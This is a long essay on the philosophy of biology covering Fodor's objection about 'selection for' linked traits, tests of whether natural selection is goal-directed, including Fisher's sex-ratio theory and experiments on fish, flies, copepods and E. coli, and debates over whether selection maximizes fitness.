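In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for a trait in organisms. There is selection of a trait if the individuals that have it are on average fitter than those that lack it. There is selection for a trait if having it *causes* organisms to survive and reproduce better.

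Philosophers call a sentence intensional (with an *s*) if replacing a description in it with another description of the same things can turn it from true to false. *It Got Eaten* (Godfrey-Smith, 2010) gives the example of Bob, who may think that the morning star is bright without thinking that the evening star is, although both are the planet Venus. "There was selection for smallness" is intensional, because replacing "smallness" with "greenness" makes it false. "The green balls reached the bottom" is not, because the green balls are the small balls, so "the small balls reached the bottom" must also be true.

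### Fodor's argument

Frogs snap at flies. Suppose that in a certain pond every small dark moving thing is a fly. Each snap at a fly is then also a snap at a small dark moving thing, and it feeds the frog equally well whichever way we describe it. Fodor asks whether selection favored snapping at flies or snapping at small dark moving things. He came to the question from the philosophy of mind, where some philosophers hoped that a frog's evolutionary history would determine what its mental states are about.

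Fodor published his argument in a 2007 essay, *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, and set it out step by step in *Against Darwinism* (2008). He expanded it with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in the book *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Both are atheists who accept that living things share ancestors, and they object only to natural selection as the explanation of how species change. The argument goes roughly like this:

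1. Traits come linked. Often every organism in a population that has one trait also has another, and the reverse.
2. To explain a trait as an adaptation, a biologist must claim that there was selection for that trait and not for the traits linked to it.
3. Such a claim depends on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different, for instance if the linked traits had come apart.
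4. Only two things could make the right counterfactuals true: the intentions of an agent who does the selecting, or laws about which traits win against which others.
5. Natural selection has no mind, so it has no intentions.
6. There are no such laws.
7. The theory of natural selection therefore cannot explain why organisms have the traits they have.

Fodor illustrates the fourth premise with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots, so her plants end up with elaborate roots. But she is breeding for price, because price is what she has in mind, and if small-rooted plants started to sell for more, she would choose those. For the sixth premise, Fodor points out that a trait's value depends on nearly everything else about an animal and its surroundings. A large body deters some predators but makes it harder to run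 from others. There are many large animals and many small ones, and Fodor sees no general truth about which size is better.

### What causes can settle

Most critics rejected the fourth premise because it leaves out causes. Godfrey-Smith imagines animals whose outer color always matches the color of some internal part that nobody normally sees. In the moths' case, all dark moths might have dark guts and all light moths pale ones. When a bird spots a light moth against sooty bark and eats it, the moth dies because of its wing color, not its gut color. The same can be true of a thousand moths. Dark wings then spread because they help moths survive, and dark guts spread because moths inherit them along with the wings.

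Experiments can test such a story. On sooty bark, 60 percent of the dark moths survive, against 50 percent of the light ones. A biologist could breed or paint moths with the two missing combinations, dark wings with pale guts and light wings with dark guts. If the first group survives at 60 percent and the second at 50, the wings make the whole difference. If the results are the other way round, the guts do. If both groups survive at 55 percent, each trait contributes half. Sober explains that geneticists do something similar when two genes always occur together. They disable one gene, then the other, then both, and compare how the animals fare.

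Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept this kind of reasoning elsewhere. They write that if you get tipsy on whiskey with ice, you can find out which ingredient did it by trying each without the other. In their 2010 review of the book, the philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher took it to deny that there is any fact about which of two linked traits causes reproductive success. That denial would threaten every science that tries to tell causes from correlations.

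Dennett's first reply was less direct. In biology, a "spandrel" is a trait that arises as a by-product, like the triangular spaces that appear when a builder rests a dome on arches. In a letter reproduced in Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* (2007), Dennett argues that the idea of a spandrel presupposes adaptations, since spandrels need arches. Fodor answered that this is clear enough when there is an architect, but he was asking whether the distinction between adaptations and by-products makes sense without one. His answer is fair, because Dennett's letter assumes the distinction without explaining it. In a later paper, *Granny versus mother nature*, Dennett accuses Fodor of missing the main attraction of Darwin's theory, which is that it explains how meaning can arise in small steps from things that have none. The question here doesn't require so large a claim, because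 the holes in Sober's toy sort balls by size even though they have nothing like a mind.

Fodor partly concedes the point about the toy in *Against Darwinism*, where he accepts that a filter with round holes sorts marbles by shape even if all the round ones are red. He explains this by the filter's structure, without appealing to a mind or to a law of selection. Sober asks why similar mechanisms in nature could not do the same for organisms. In the 2010 book, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object instead that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user. Someone sifting flour wants the small grains, and someone panning for gold wants the large pieces. Sober agrees that somebody has to stipulate whether the top or the bottom of the toy counts as winning. But the toy sorts by size, not color, either way, and in nature nobody has to stipulate anything, because survival and reproduction determine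 which types become common.

### "Selection doesn't focus"

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say that critics like Block and Kitcher misread them. In their replies to critics, *What Darwin Got Wrong: Update for the paperback edition*, they call it "preposterous" to deny that one of two linked traits can cause success while the other does not, and they agree that scientists can find out which is which. But they deny that natural selection can distinguish the two. As Fodor put it in the *Letters* of the London Review of Books (29 November 2007), "Selection doesn't focus: it just happens." They argue that scientists can run experiments, look inside a mechanism or ask its builder, whereas selection can only respond to correlations between traits and fitness, which are the same for linked traits.

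This last remark is true, but it undermines the argument. If selection just happens, it is only certain organisms living, dying and reproducing for certain reasons, and there is no further task of noticing those reasons. Godfrey-Smith thinks Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini make the mistake they criticize in others by treating selection as something beyond these events. The holes in the toy let a small ball through without having to recognize that it is small. Linked traits can also separate without a scientist's help. Mutation, or the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, sometimes produces a moth with dark wings and a pale gut, and birds will overlook it as often as they overlook other dark moths.

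Their other reply is that the definition of "selection for" may make the theory circular. Biologists claim that dark wings spread because there was selection for them. If this only means that dark wings caused reproductive success, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue, the theory amounts to saying that a trait causes success because it causes success. They compare this to explaining that John is unmarried by saying that he is a bachelor.

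But the theory explains why most moths are dark *now*, and its explanation is that dark wings helped earlier moths survive. These are different facts, since dark moths could have become common by drift, and dark wings could have helped moths survive without becoming common if moths did not inherit their color. A blog post, Specter of Reason's *Fodor & Piattelli-Palmarini Meet Godfrey-Smith* (2010), makes much the same point. Explaining a trait's presence in the population by its effect on reproduction is not circular.

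This leaves the sixth premise, about laws. Sober thinks biology has many laws, though biologists call them models, and his example is R. A. Fisher's work on sex ratios. Suppose a population of 60 males and 40 females produces 120 young. Each has one father and one mother, so the males average two offspring and the females three. If mating is random and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, parents who produce daughters will have more grandchildren, so there is selection for producing daughters. This holds for any species that meets the conditions, and it supports counterfactuals, since with 60 females and 40 males there would be selection for producing sons.

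Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that such models are not causal explanations, and that general laws of selection would be hopelessly complicated. They argue that the law of gravity needs to mention only masses and distances, while a law about fitness would have to mention every kind of creature and environment. They may be right that no single law covers all adaptations, and Sober agrees that little of substance can be said about what all adaptations have in common. But Fisher's model does identify a cause, the shortage of one sex, and a theory can consist of many models that each cover one kind of case. Physics has separate laws for gravity and electricity and a common law for how forces produce motion. Sober similarly distinguishes laws about what gives rise to selection from laws about how selection then affects a population, such as the rule for the moths.

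Even if there were no laws of selection, claims about particular cases could be true. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because rain made the ground too muddy for a cavalry charge, and they do not think this requires a law about mud. They also accept that polar bears are white partly because whiter bears more often escaped notice. They call this kind of explanation "natural history" and deny that it amounts to a theory. Whether they are right matters for what biology can achieve, but "selection optimized the moths for concealment" is a claim about one population's history, so natural history is enough to make it true or false.

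### Properties that never came apart

Wing color and gut color are easy to separate because they belong to different parts of the moth. In a 2007 essay, Fodor raises a harder case. He asks whether there was selection for polar bears' being white or for their matching their surroundings, and says he doesn't know.

Tim Lewens, one of two Cambridge philosophers who replied in the letters of the *London Review of Books* (1 November 2007), suggests dyeing some bears green. If they do as well as before, that is evidence that selection favored warm fur and whiteness came along with it. If they do worse, the test cannot show whether whiteness or matching the background was responsible, because the dye removes both. Lewens does not think this matters, since being white is how the bears match the snow. The writer Steven Poole, on the blog Unspeak, goes further, saying that whiteness and matching the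 background are the same trait for a polar bear. But they are not the same in general, and Fodor pointed out that an experimenter could separate them by putting white bears against an orange background.

Simon Blackburn thinks polar bears were plainly selected for camouflage. Mountain hares and ptarmigan change color with the seasons, and white helps an animal only where it matches the background. Fodor objected that hares played no part in the evolution of polar bears. He was right that evidence about what helps animals in general does not settle what happened in one lineage. In a joint letter to the London Review of Books (2008), Blackburn, Lewens, Kitcher and two biologists conceded that the question may have no single correct answer, but argued that selection still explains the bears' color. Whiter bears were better at sneaking up on seals, so they ate better and left more young.

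In that explanation, white fur matched the snow, the match hid the bear, and being hidden helped the bear catch more seals. By Sober's definition, there was selection for each of these because each helped cause reproductive success. The color of a bear's liver is not part of this causal chain, so there was no selection for it. The causal account therefore rules out many candidates for X, but it can leave more than one.

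Imagine one kind of frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and another that snaps only at flies. In a pond where all such things are flies, both catch 20 flies in 20 snaps. If half of the moving specks are pellets instead, the first kind catches only ten flies in 20 snaps, while the second still catches 20. But if no pellets ever fell on the ancestral pond, the two kinds left equally many offspring, unless one kind of eye took more energy to grow. So there was selection for snapping at flies over not snapping at them, but no selection for snapping at flies rather than at specks in general.

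We can still learn something about the frogs from causes. Flies fed them because flies are nutritious, not because they are dark, though darkness and movement may have triggered the snap. We can reasonably say that the snapping is for "catching flies", "catching food" or "catching small dark moving things", and no event in the frogs' past favors one answer over the others. Millikan may well be right that evolutionary history is definite here, since every snap and every meal was a definite event, but a definite history need not settle every question about purposes. Dennett, who argued with Ringen over what Mother Nature "had in mind", expects some of these questions to have no answer.

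Fodor raises the same difficulty about motives. Some parents might care about their children's welfare for its own sake, and others might care only about spreading their genes. If both motives lead to the same actions, they lead to the same number of surviving children, so selection favors neither.

On the literal reading, how precisely we can say what selection optimized for depends on which stretch of history we look at. While the bark was dark, the dark moths were also the hidden ones, and both traits were causes of survival. Concealment helped in all twenty generations, but darkness helped only in the ten on dark bark. The longer history therefore better supports "Selection optimized the moths for concealment", though still only in the weak sense of "optimized". For the frogs, a literal reader has to accept several equally true answers or settle for a vaguer one, such as "feeding".

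On the as-if reading, the biologist imagines a designer. Designers usually know what they want, so the trait's purpose looks more definite than the history that produced it. This is harmless while conditions stay the same, because a frog designed to catch flies and a frog designed to catch specks would behave identically in their original pond. It becomes risky when conditions change. A biologist who assumes that frogs are designed to catch flies may predict that they will ignore pellets, but only studying the frog's eye and brain, or testing frogs with pellets, will show whether they do.

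The metaphorical reading avoids the problem because it can be restated in causal terms, without the word "for". Fodor demanded that anyone who uses metaphors about Mother Nature's intentions say what they literally mean. This is easy to do in the case of the frogs. Those that snapped at small dark moving things got enough to eat, because those things were flies.

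## Does selection behave like a goal-directed system?

The frogs' history didn't settle whether they snap at flies or at specks, but we can also identify a system's goal by disturbing it and watching whether it recovers. A homing torpedo steers back toward a ship after a current pushes it off course, so an observer can tell what it is heading for without knowing who built it. Mayr argued that selection has no goals because no program sets them, but since the 1940s scientists and philosophers have proposed tests for goals that do not require a program. If a population evolving by selection passes these tests, selection may have goals in a stronger sense than the one in which a ball rolling downhill "optimizes".

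### Feedback and the missing mouse

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed the best-known early test for goal-directed behavior in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They call behavior purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving thing reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo passes this test, but a clock fails even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its hands do not move toward any final condition.

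A target-seeking torpedo works by negative feedback. It uses signals from the target to detect how far off course it is and steers to reduce the error. Badly adjusted feedback causes overshooting, which Rosenblueth and colleagues compare with the movements of patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguish predictive from non-predictive behavior. A cat runs toward where a mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to. If selection is goal-directed at all, it is non-predictive, like the amoeba's behavior.

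Selection on the moths on sooty bark fails the feedback test. The ratio of dark moths to light is multiplied by 1.2 each generation, whether dark moths make up 1 percent or 99 percent of the population. Nothing in the process depends on how far the population is from being all dark, and change stops only because no light moths are left.

The definition also has trouble with cases where the goal object is absent. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that a cat may crouch in front of a hole with no mouse in it. The cat is after a mouse, but there is no mouse for it to stand in any relation to or receive a signal from. This objection matters even more for selection, because there is no existing all-dark population for the moths to approach.

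### Many routes to one end

Two writers of the 1950s avoided the problem by defining a goal as a state that a system tends to reach. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite considered behavior goal-directed if it reaches the same end through different causal chains under a wide range of conditions. The cat at the empty hole qualifies because it would have caught a mouse under many other conditions. Gerd Sommerhoff emphasized how responses match circumstances. When a hunter follows a flying bird with a gun, the bird's position and the gun's angle change together in the way needed for a hit.

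Braithwaite's condition seems to count a ball in a bowl as goal-directed, since the ball ends up at the bottom wherever you release it and comes back if you nudge it. Ernest Nagel tried to exclude the ball by requiring that the disturbance and the correction be independent variables. A governor, for example, keeps an engine at a steady speed by adjusting the fuel as the load changes. Without the governor, any load could occur with any fuel setting, so matching them takes a mechanism. In the bowl, the ball's position itself fixes the force that pulls it back, and there is no mechanism to disconnect.

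The paleobiologist Daniel McShea doubts that this distinction works, because a governor obeys physical laws just as a ball does. He keeps two of Nagel's marks of goal-directed behavior: persistence, which is returning to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity, which is finding the path from different starting points. In McShea's view, both arise when a thing sits inside a larger "field" that guides it without fixing its every movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an embryo, in which gradients of gene expression direct the cells. Similarly, the sound of a ship guides a torpedo, and the earth's magnetic field guides a sea turtle to the beach where it hatched. Because the field is already present, the explanation doesn't require future events to cause present behavior.

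McShea applies this to evolution by treating a species' surroundings as its field. One of his examples is a rail, a ground-feeding bird that flew from Madagascar to the island of Aldabra. The island probably had no predators, and the birds became flightless. The sea later covered the island, and the flightless birds died out. When the island emerged again, rails from Madagascar recolonized it and evolved flightlessness a second time.

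McShea accepts that the ball in the bowl is also goal-directed, though only slightly. In a 2025 critique cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, García-Valdecasa argues that McShea's theory is too permissive to make sense of purpose in biology.

The AI researcher Alex Flint reached a similar position in 2020. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations toward a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It still reaches the same answer if someone overwrites its estimate mid-run. Billiard balls are not an optimizing system because moving one changes where they all come to rest, and a satellite is not one because a push leaves it in a new orbit.

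Flint also counts the ball as a weak case, and compares it with a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier would stop a ball rolling on its own, but the robot would lift it over. A tiny change to the robot's memory would also give it a new target, whereas sending the ball elsewhere without the robot requires reshaping the valley.

The moth population meets these looser standards fairly well. After ten generations on sooty bark, it is 86 percent dark. If a storm then leaves equal numbers of each color, the population returns to 86 percent in ten more generations. A population that starts at 10 percent dark reaches that level in about 22 generations, but one with no dark moths never reaches it unless a mutation produces one. Changing the target requires changing the bark or the birds, which is more like reshaping the valley than editing the robot's memory.

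Selection therefore still has a goal under the looser definitions, but the objection about the ball shows how weak that claim is. The useful part of the claim is the prediction that a population will return to its earlier state after a disturbance, which biologists have tested with the ratio of males to females.

### Why the sex ratio corrects itself

Fisher's sex-ratio model contains the feedback that the moth example lacks. Parents who produce more of the rarer sex have more grandchildren. If 20 males and 80 females produce 160 young, males average eight offspring and females two, so parents with ten sons can expect 80 grandchildren and parents with ten daughters only 20. If the tendency to produce sons is heritable, it spreads, and its advantage shrinks as males become more common. With 50 of each sex, males and females both average 3.2 offspring, so no mix of sons and daughters yields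 more grandchildren than another. If males become the majority, parents of daughters have the advantage.

Strictly, Fisher's equilibrium equalizes the total effort parents put into sons and daughters, rather than their numbers. If a son takes twice as much effort to raise as a daughter, the population settles at one son for every two daughters. Males then average twice as many offspring as females, so a given amount of parental effort yields the same number of grandchildren either way. The argument also assumes, among other things, that mating is random across a large population. The equilibrium is different where brothers compete with one another for mates, as in many parasitic wasps.

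A designer working for the good of the species would often choose a different sex ratio from the one selection produces. Why Evolution Is True's *Another case of individual selection trumping group selection* (2013) quotes a textbook's remark that a population with more females could grow faster. Selection within the population still favors the rarer sex. An observer would therefore have to infer the "goal" from which parents have more grandchildren, rather than from what would benefit the population.

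This is negative feedback in the engineers' sense, since the size and direction of the correction depend on the error. It is less clear that it meets Nagel's requirement of independence. The reproductive benefit of producing sons can be calculated from the current ratio, much as the pull on the ball can be calculated from its position. The population's response is more independent, because it depends on heritable variation, which may be absent. In most mammals and birds, sex chromosomes separate evenly when sperm or eggs form, so about half of all offspring are male whatever the ratio in the population. The prevalence of equal ratios is therefore poor evidence that selection maintains them, and biologists needed species in which the ratio could evolve to test whether it does.

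### Pushing the ratio away from half

In the Atlantic silverside, a small fish, both genes and water temperature affect whether a larva becomes male or female. David Conover and David Van Voorhees kept five populations for five to six years at constant temperatures that initially produced highly skewed sex ratios. As they report in *Evolution of a balanced sex ratio by frequency-dependent selection in a fish* (1990), the rarer sex became more common over later generations until the sexes were balanced.

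Alexandra Basolo worked with the southern platyfish, which has three kinds of sex chromosome. Fish with XX, WX or WY are female, and those with XY or YY are male. Most pairings produce equal numbers of sons and daughters, but a WX mother and an XY father average one son to three daughters, and an XX mother and a YY father have only sons. An experimenter can therefore skew a population's sex ratio by choosing its founders. In Basolo's 1994 experiment, skewed populations moved toward equal numbers of males and females along the paths that computer simulations had predicted.

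A second experiment, reported in *The effect of intrasexual fitness differences on genotype frequency stability* (Basolo 2001), began at the balance point, with two tanks of 104 platyfish each, half of them male. The X chromosomes carried a gene for early maturity. After 28 weeks, XX females had risen from 4 to 14 percent of the fish in both tanks, and WY females had fallen from 36 percent to 30 in one tank and 27 in the other, but males still made up 47 and 49 percent. Many combinations of genotypes give an equal sex ratio, and the populations had moved from one such combination to another. This looks like Braithwaite's single end reached by varied routes. However, 28 weeks is only a few generations, and four of the six possible pairings produce broods with equal numbers of males and females, so ordinary inheritance may have kept the ratio steady with little effect from selection.

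An experiment with the fruit fly *Drosophila mediopunctata* gives a better idea of how strong the correction is. Some males carry an X chromosome that makes them father mostly daughters. In 1998 Antonio Bernardo Carvalho and colleagues used it to set up populations with only 16 percent males. Genes on other chromosomes that favored producing sons then accumulated, and after 49 generations the share of males had reached 32 percent. They calculated that it would take 330 generations, or 29 years, to reach 49 percent.

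Fisher's arithmetic helps explain why the sex ratio changes so slowly as it nears equality. When 16 percent of a population is male, a son yields 5.25 times as many grandchildren as a daughter (84/16). At 32 percent male, a son yields about 2.1 times as many, and at 49 percent only 1.04 times. Selection toward an equal ratio therefore weakens as the ratio gets closer to equal, just as the force pulling a ball toward the bottom of a bowl weakens where the bowl flattens.

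Basolo objects that neither the silverside study nor the fruit-fly study established that sons and daughters take equal resources to produce. If one sex takes more, the equilibrium would not be at equal numbers. Tai (2014) nevertheless considers the fruit-fly experiment the only earlier test that met all the assumptions of Fisher's theory (*The extraordinary sex ratios in the splash pool copepod Tigriopus californicus*).

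The copepod in Tai's own experiment is a tiny crustacean with no sex chromosomes, and many genes influence its sex. Breeders had selected some lines for broods with few males (about 12 to 22 percent) and others for broods with many (73 to 77 percent). Tai followed these lines for up to 17 generations after the artificial selection ended, and nearly all moved toward an even sex ratio.

The lines approached an equal sex ratio at very different speeds. Where each generation fully replaced the last, Tai's fitted curves predict that the fastest lines would come within five percentage points of equality in five generations and the slowest in 49. Lines in which parents went on breeding alongside their offspring changed more slowly, and one male-biased set did not change at all. Some of the unselected lines, from San Diego, also stayed mostly female with no significant trend. The same deviation from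 equality can thus produce a quick correction, a slow one or none, depending largely on heritable variation. A thermostat that corrected temperature this unevenly would be a poor one, but the sex ratio did move in the predicted direction in most of the lines.

### Different starts and different ends

An equal sex ratio is an unusually definite target. For most traits, nobody can calculate the end state in advance, so biologists have started populations at different points and checked whether they end up alike.

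In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues took one bacterium from each of twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that had evolved on the sugar glucose for 2,000 generations. They used each one to found three new populations and grew all 36 on a different sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations. The founders had differed widely in how well they grew on maltose. By the end, the 36 populations had similar fitness, so adaptation had erased most of the differences due to history. Cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness, still depended much more than fitness did on a population's founder and on chance.

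So these populations reached the same end if that end is growing well on maltose, but not if it includes cell size. The range of starting points was also narrow, because all the founders descended from a common ancestor that lived only 2,000 generations earlier.

Richard Lenski began the experiment on the twelve glucose populations in 1988. Every day the researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh broth, and regularly freeze samples so that later bacteria can compete against their ancestors. Fitness rose in all twelve populations. After 50,000 generations the bacteria grew on average about 70 percent faster than the original strain when the two competed, and their fitness was still rising.

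The broth also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it and grew much larger. The other eleven, which had the same ancestor and the same broth, did not evolve it over tens of thousands of further generations. When Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted the citrate-using population from its frozen samples, citrate users appeared again mainly in cultures begun from later samples. Some earlier change in the lineage had evidently made the ability easier to evolve. If selection had citrate use as a goal, it should have reached it in more than one of the twelve populations, or at least as readily from the early samples as from the late ones.

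### Trends across the history of life

A species' surroundings also change over millions of years. Flint allows a definition under which a system need only tend toward its target until some date. By that definition, the moths optimize for darkness until the bark turns pale in generation ten. McShea similarly requires a field to stay stable for a long time compared with the changes it guides. The flightless rails passed McShea's tests twice, each time only while the island stayed above water.

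McShea argues that most proposed large-scale trends, such as increasing body size, would count as goal-directed if they happened and had physical causes, even if the trait gave no general advantage. Suppose the first species in a group of birds is about as small as a bird can be. Its descendant species become larger or smaller at random, but any that fall below the limit die out. The average size then rises because sizes can spread only upward. McShea counts this as goal-directed because selection against tiny birds maintains the limit. But if one of the larger species shrank a little, nothing would push it back up. The average rises in the way that a gas spreads out from the corner of a room, and calling this a goal weakens the word even more than applying it to the ball, which has a place to return to.

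Desmond writes in *Natural Selection, Plasticity, and the Rationale for Largest-Scale Trends* that many have argued there is no reason for selection to increase body size or complexity across the whole of evolutionary history. As an exception, Desmond proposes that selection should tend to favor ways of coping with variation, because environments inevitably vary. One such way is phenotypic plasticity, the capacity of organisms with the same genes to develop differently in different conditions, as when a plant grows broader leaves in shade. Such a trend would give evolution a kind of direction but no end state, because what an organism needs to cope with depends on which conditions vary.

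Defining selection's goal as "whatever reproduces best in the present surroundings" would make the goal permanent, but any outcome of selection would fit that definition, including the dark moths, the pale moths and both generations of flightless rails. "Equal investment in sons and daughters" is a much better candidate, because an experimenter can use it to predict which way a skewed population should move, and an experiment can prove it wrong.

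## Does selection maximize fitness?

When biologists say what selection optimizes in general, and not just in a case like the sex ratio, they usually name fitness. One textbook on animal behavior states that individuals "should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness". Population geneticists, who calculate how gene frequencies change, mostly doubt that selection maximizes anything. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), quotes both camps and finds four different claims behind the word "maximize":

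| | Where the population settles | While the population is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | The population is stable only where mean fitness is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises mean fitness |
| Individual fitness | The population is stable only where every organism has the best phenotype available | Selection reliably moves the population toward that state |

Birch (2017) argues in *Fitness Maximization* that none of the four claims entails any of the others. For instance, a biologist who has shown that mean fitness rises has not shown that any organism ends up with the best phenotype (its form and behavior, as opposed to its genes).

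### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, according to which the rate of increase in fitness at any time equals the genetic variance in fitness at that time. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that selection can never lower a population's mean fitness. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics and gave it "the supreme position among the biological sciences".

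The moths on sooty bark fit the theorem exactly. If half the moths are dark, and 60 percent of them survive compared with 50 percent of the others, the variance in survival is 0.0025. In a population with separate generations, we divide this variance by the mean fitness of 0.55 to get the predicted increase, 0.0045. Mean survival rises by that amount in one generation, from 0.55 to 0.5545.

In sexual organisms, the relevant quantity is the *additive* genetic variance. Parents pass on single genes rather than whole combinations, so Fisher gave each gene variant an average effect, roughly the change in fitness from adding one copy of it to a randomly chosen individual. Adding up the effects of an individual's gene variants gives its predicted fitness, and the additive variance is the variance of these predictions.

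For four decades, most geneticists thought Fisher's fundamental theorem described the total change in mean fitness. They could construct populations in which mean fitness fell, so they concluded that the theorem held only in special cases. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that they had misread it. He put much of the blame on Fisher, and called one of Fisher's definitions "the most confusing published scientific writing I know of".

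Price divided the change in mean fitness into two parts. One part comes from changes in gene frequencies, with the average effect of each gene held fixed. The other comes from changes in those effects, which Fisher attributed to the environment. Fisher's theorem is about the first part only, and for that part it is true in general. But Fisher used "environment" broadly to include climate, competing species and the other genes in the population, so when one gene becomes more common, the environment of the others changes.

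Fisher neglected the total change in mean fitness because it has to stay near zero over time. A species whose numbers kept growing quickly would overrun the earth, and one whose numbers kept shrinking would die out. He pictured selection as constantly raising fitness while a deteriorating environment lowered it. Price was less impressed by this improvement because the standard of fitness changes from one instant to the next. He wrote that it "does not necessarily get anywhere", and he thought mean fitness was about as likely to fall under selection as to rise.

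### Defectors spread and mean fitness falls

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, shows how selection can lower mean fitness. Suppose that asexual organisms meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators leave three offspring each, and two defectors leave one each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves five and the cooperator none. Defecting therefore yields more offspring with either partner, five instead of three with a cooperator and one instead of none with a defector.

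If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators average 3x offspring and defectors 1 + 4x. Defectors always average 1 + x more, so they spread until no cooperators are left. The mean for the whole population is 1 + 3x − x². As defectors spread, selection alone lowers this mean at every step, from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects.

The theorem still holds. When half the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.5 offspring, defectors 3, and the population 2.25. In the next generation only a third cooperate. If the two types still had fitnesses of 1.5 and 3, the mean would now be 2.5, a rise of 0.25. The theorem gives the same figure, since the variance in fitness, 0.5625, divided by the mean, 2.25, is 0.25. But because there are now fewer cooperators, both types have fewer offspring. Cooperators average 1 and defectors about 2.33, so the actual mean is 1.89.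 Fisher's part of the change is +0.25, the "environmental" part is −0.61, and the total is −0.36.

Birch objects to calling only the first part the effect of selection. Selection made defectors common, which lowered everyone's fitness, so selection caused the second part too. Okasha had suggested in 2008 that the first part is what selection would do in a constant environment. Birch replies that this suggestion is empty in cases like this one, because selection works by changing gene frequencies, and on Fisher's definition that already changes the environment.

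The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen defends Fisher. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2018), he divides the change in mean fitness into three parts: Fisher's part, a part from the way inheritance combines genes in individuals, and a part from changes in the fitness of each genotype between one year and the next. He attributes only Fisher's part to selection.

He has a good argument for leaving out the effect of new combinations. If all the plants in a population leave equally many offspring, there is no selection. If they then switch from crossing with one another to fertilizing themselves, the share of plants with two different variants of a gene halves each generation. Average height will change as a result, unless plants with two different variants are exactly midway in height between the two kinds with matching variants. Selection did not cause this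 change, and the same kind of reshuffling can alter mean fitness.

Grafen leaves out the change in each genotype's fitness because it happens after selection has acted, and selection has no foresight. This reason is less convincing, because a process can cause a later change without foresight. Sheep that graze a pasture bare cause their own hunger the next year, and the spread of defectors likewise causes the fall in fitness that follows.

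Grafen can still define the effect of selection as its immediate effect. He claims only that selection is an "improving process" and leaves maximization for another occasion. On that definition, a literal reader can truly say that selection always raises mean fitness by the standard of the moment, but this is true even of the cooperators' population in every generation of its decline.

### The best genotype cannot take over

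In the sickle-cell case, mentioned earlier as a limit on Queller's method, the obstacle is inheritance. People with one normal and one sickle copy of the gene are protected against both malaria and sickle cell disease. Suppose their fitness is 1, while people with two normal copies have a fitness of 0.85 and those with two sickle copies 0.2.

When the sickle variant is rare, nearly every copy is paired with a normal copy and helps its carrier, so the variant spreads. As it becomes common, more copies end up in people who have two. If q is the variant's share of all copies and mating is random, the average fitness of people who carry a given normal copy is 0.85(1 − q) + q, and for a given sickle copy it is (1 − q) + 0.2q. The population settles where the two are equal, at q = 0.15/0.95, or about 16 percent. About 71 percent of newborns then have two normal copies, 2 percent have two sickle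 copies, and only 27 percent have one of each, the fittest genotype.

When people with one copy of each of two gene variants are the fittest, the population can settle at an equilibrium where its members still differ greatly in fitness. Both variants have the same average effect on fitness at that point, so the additive variance is zero, and Fisher's theorem correctly gives no further change. People with the best genotype cannot pass it on reliably, because on average half the children of two such parents will have a different genotype.

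In this example, mean fitness rises from 0.85 without the sickle variant to about 0.874 where the population settles, the maximum possible under random mating. But nearly three-quarters of individuals lack the best genotype. In the prisoner's dilemma, mean fitness falls to its lowest value even though every individual ends up with the better of the two strategies.

Mean fitness reliably rises in models like this one, with a single gene, random mating and constant differences in survival. According to Birch, it need not rise without these assumptions. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran described a model with two genes in which mean fitness falls and the population stops far from any peak. Sexual reproduction breaks up successful combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm the child. When fitness depends on how common each type is, a population can even settle at a minimum of fitness.

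The biologist Peter Hammerstein thinks such genetic obstacles are often temporary. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before the end of the line. A population might stay at the sickle-cell equilibrium until a mutation protects against malaria without causing disease, and then move on. At the final stop, each organism would be doing the best it could, given what the others do. But the population gets there only if the right mutations occur before the environment changes, and we can't determine from theory alone how often that happens.

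### Grafen's Formal Darwinism

Grafen's larger project, Formal Darwinism, is about individuals. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, Grafen (2008) calls the search for a rising mean fitness a "false trail". Biologists who ask which shape of eye is best compare shapes an animal could have. Mean fitness depends on genotype frequencies in a population, which are not traits of any individual animal. Grafen therefore wants to connect the mathematics of changing gene frequencies with the mathematics of an individual's choice among options.

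For gene frequencies he uses the Price equation, introduced earlier. He assumes that there is no mutation and that each of a parent's gene copies has an equal chance of entering each egg or sperm. The second term of the equation then averages to zero, so the expected change in a gene's frequency equals the covariance, across individuals, between the gene's frequency and relative fitness. The same holds for any weighted sum of gene frequencies, so the result also covers traits that many genes influence.

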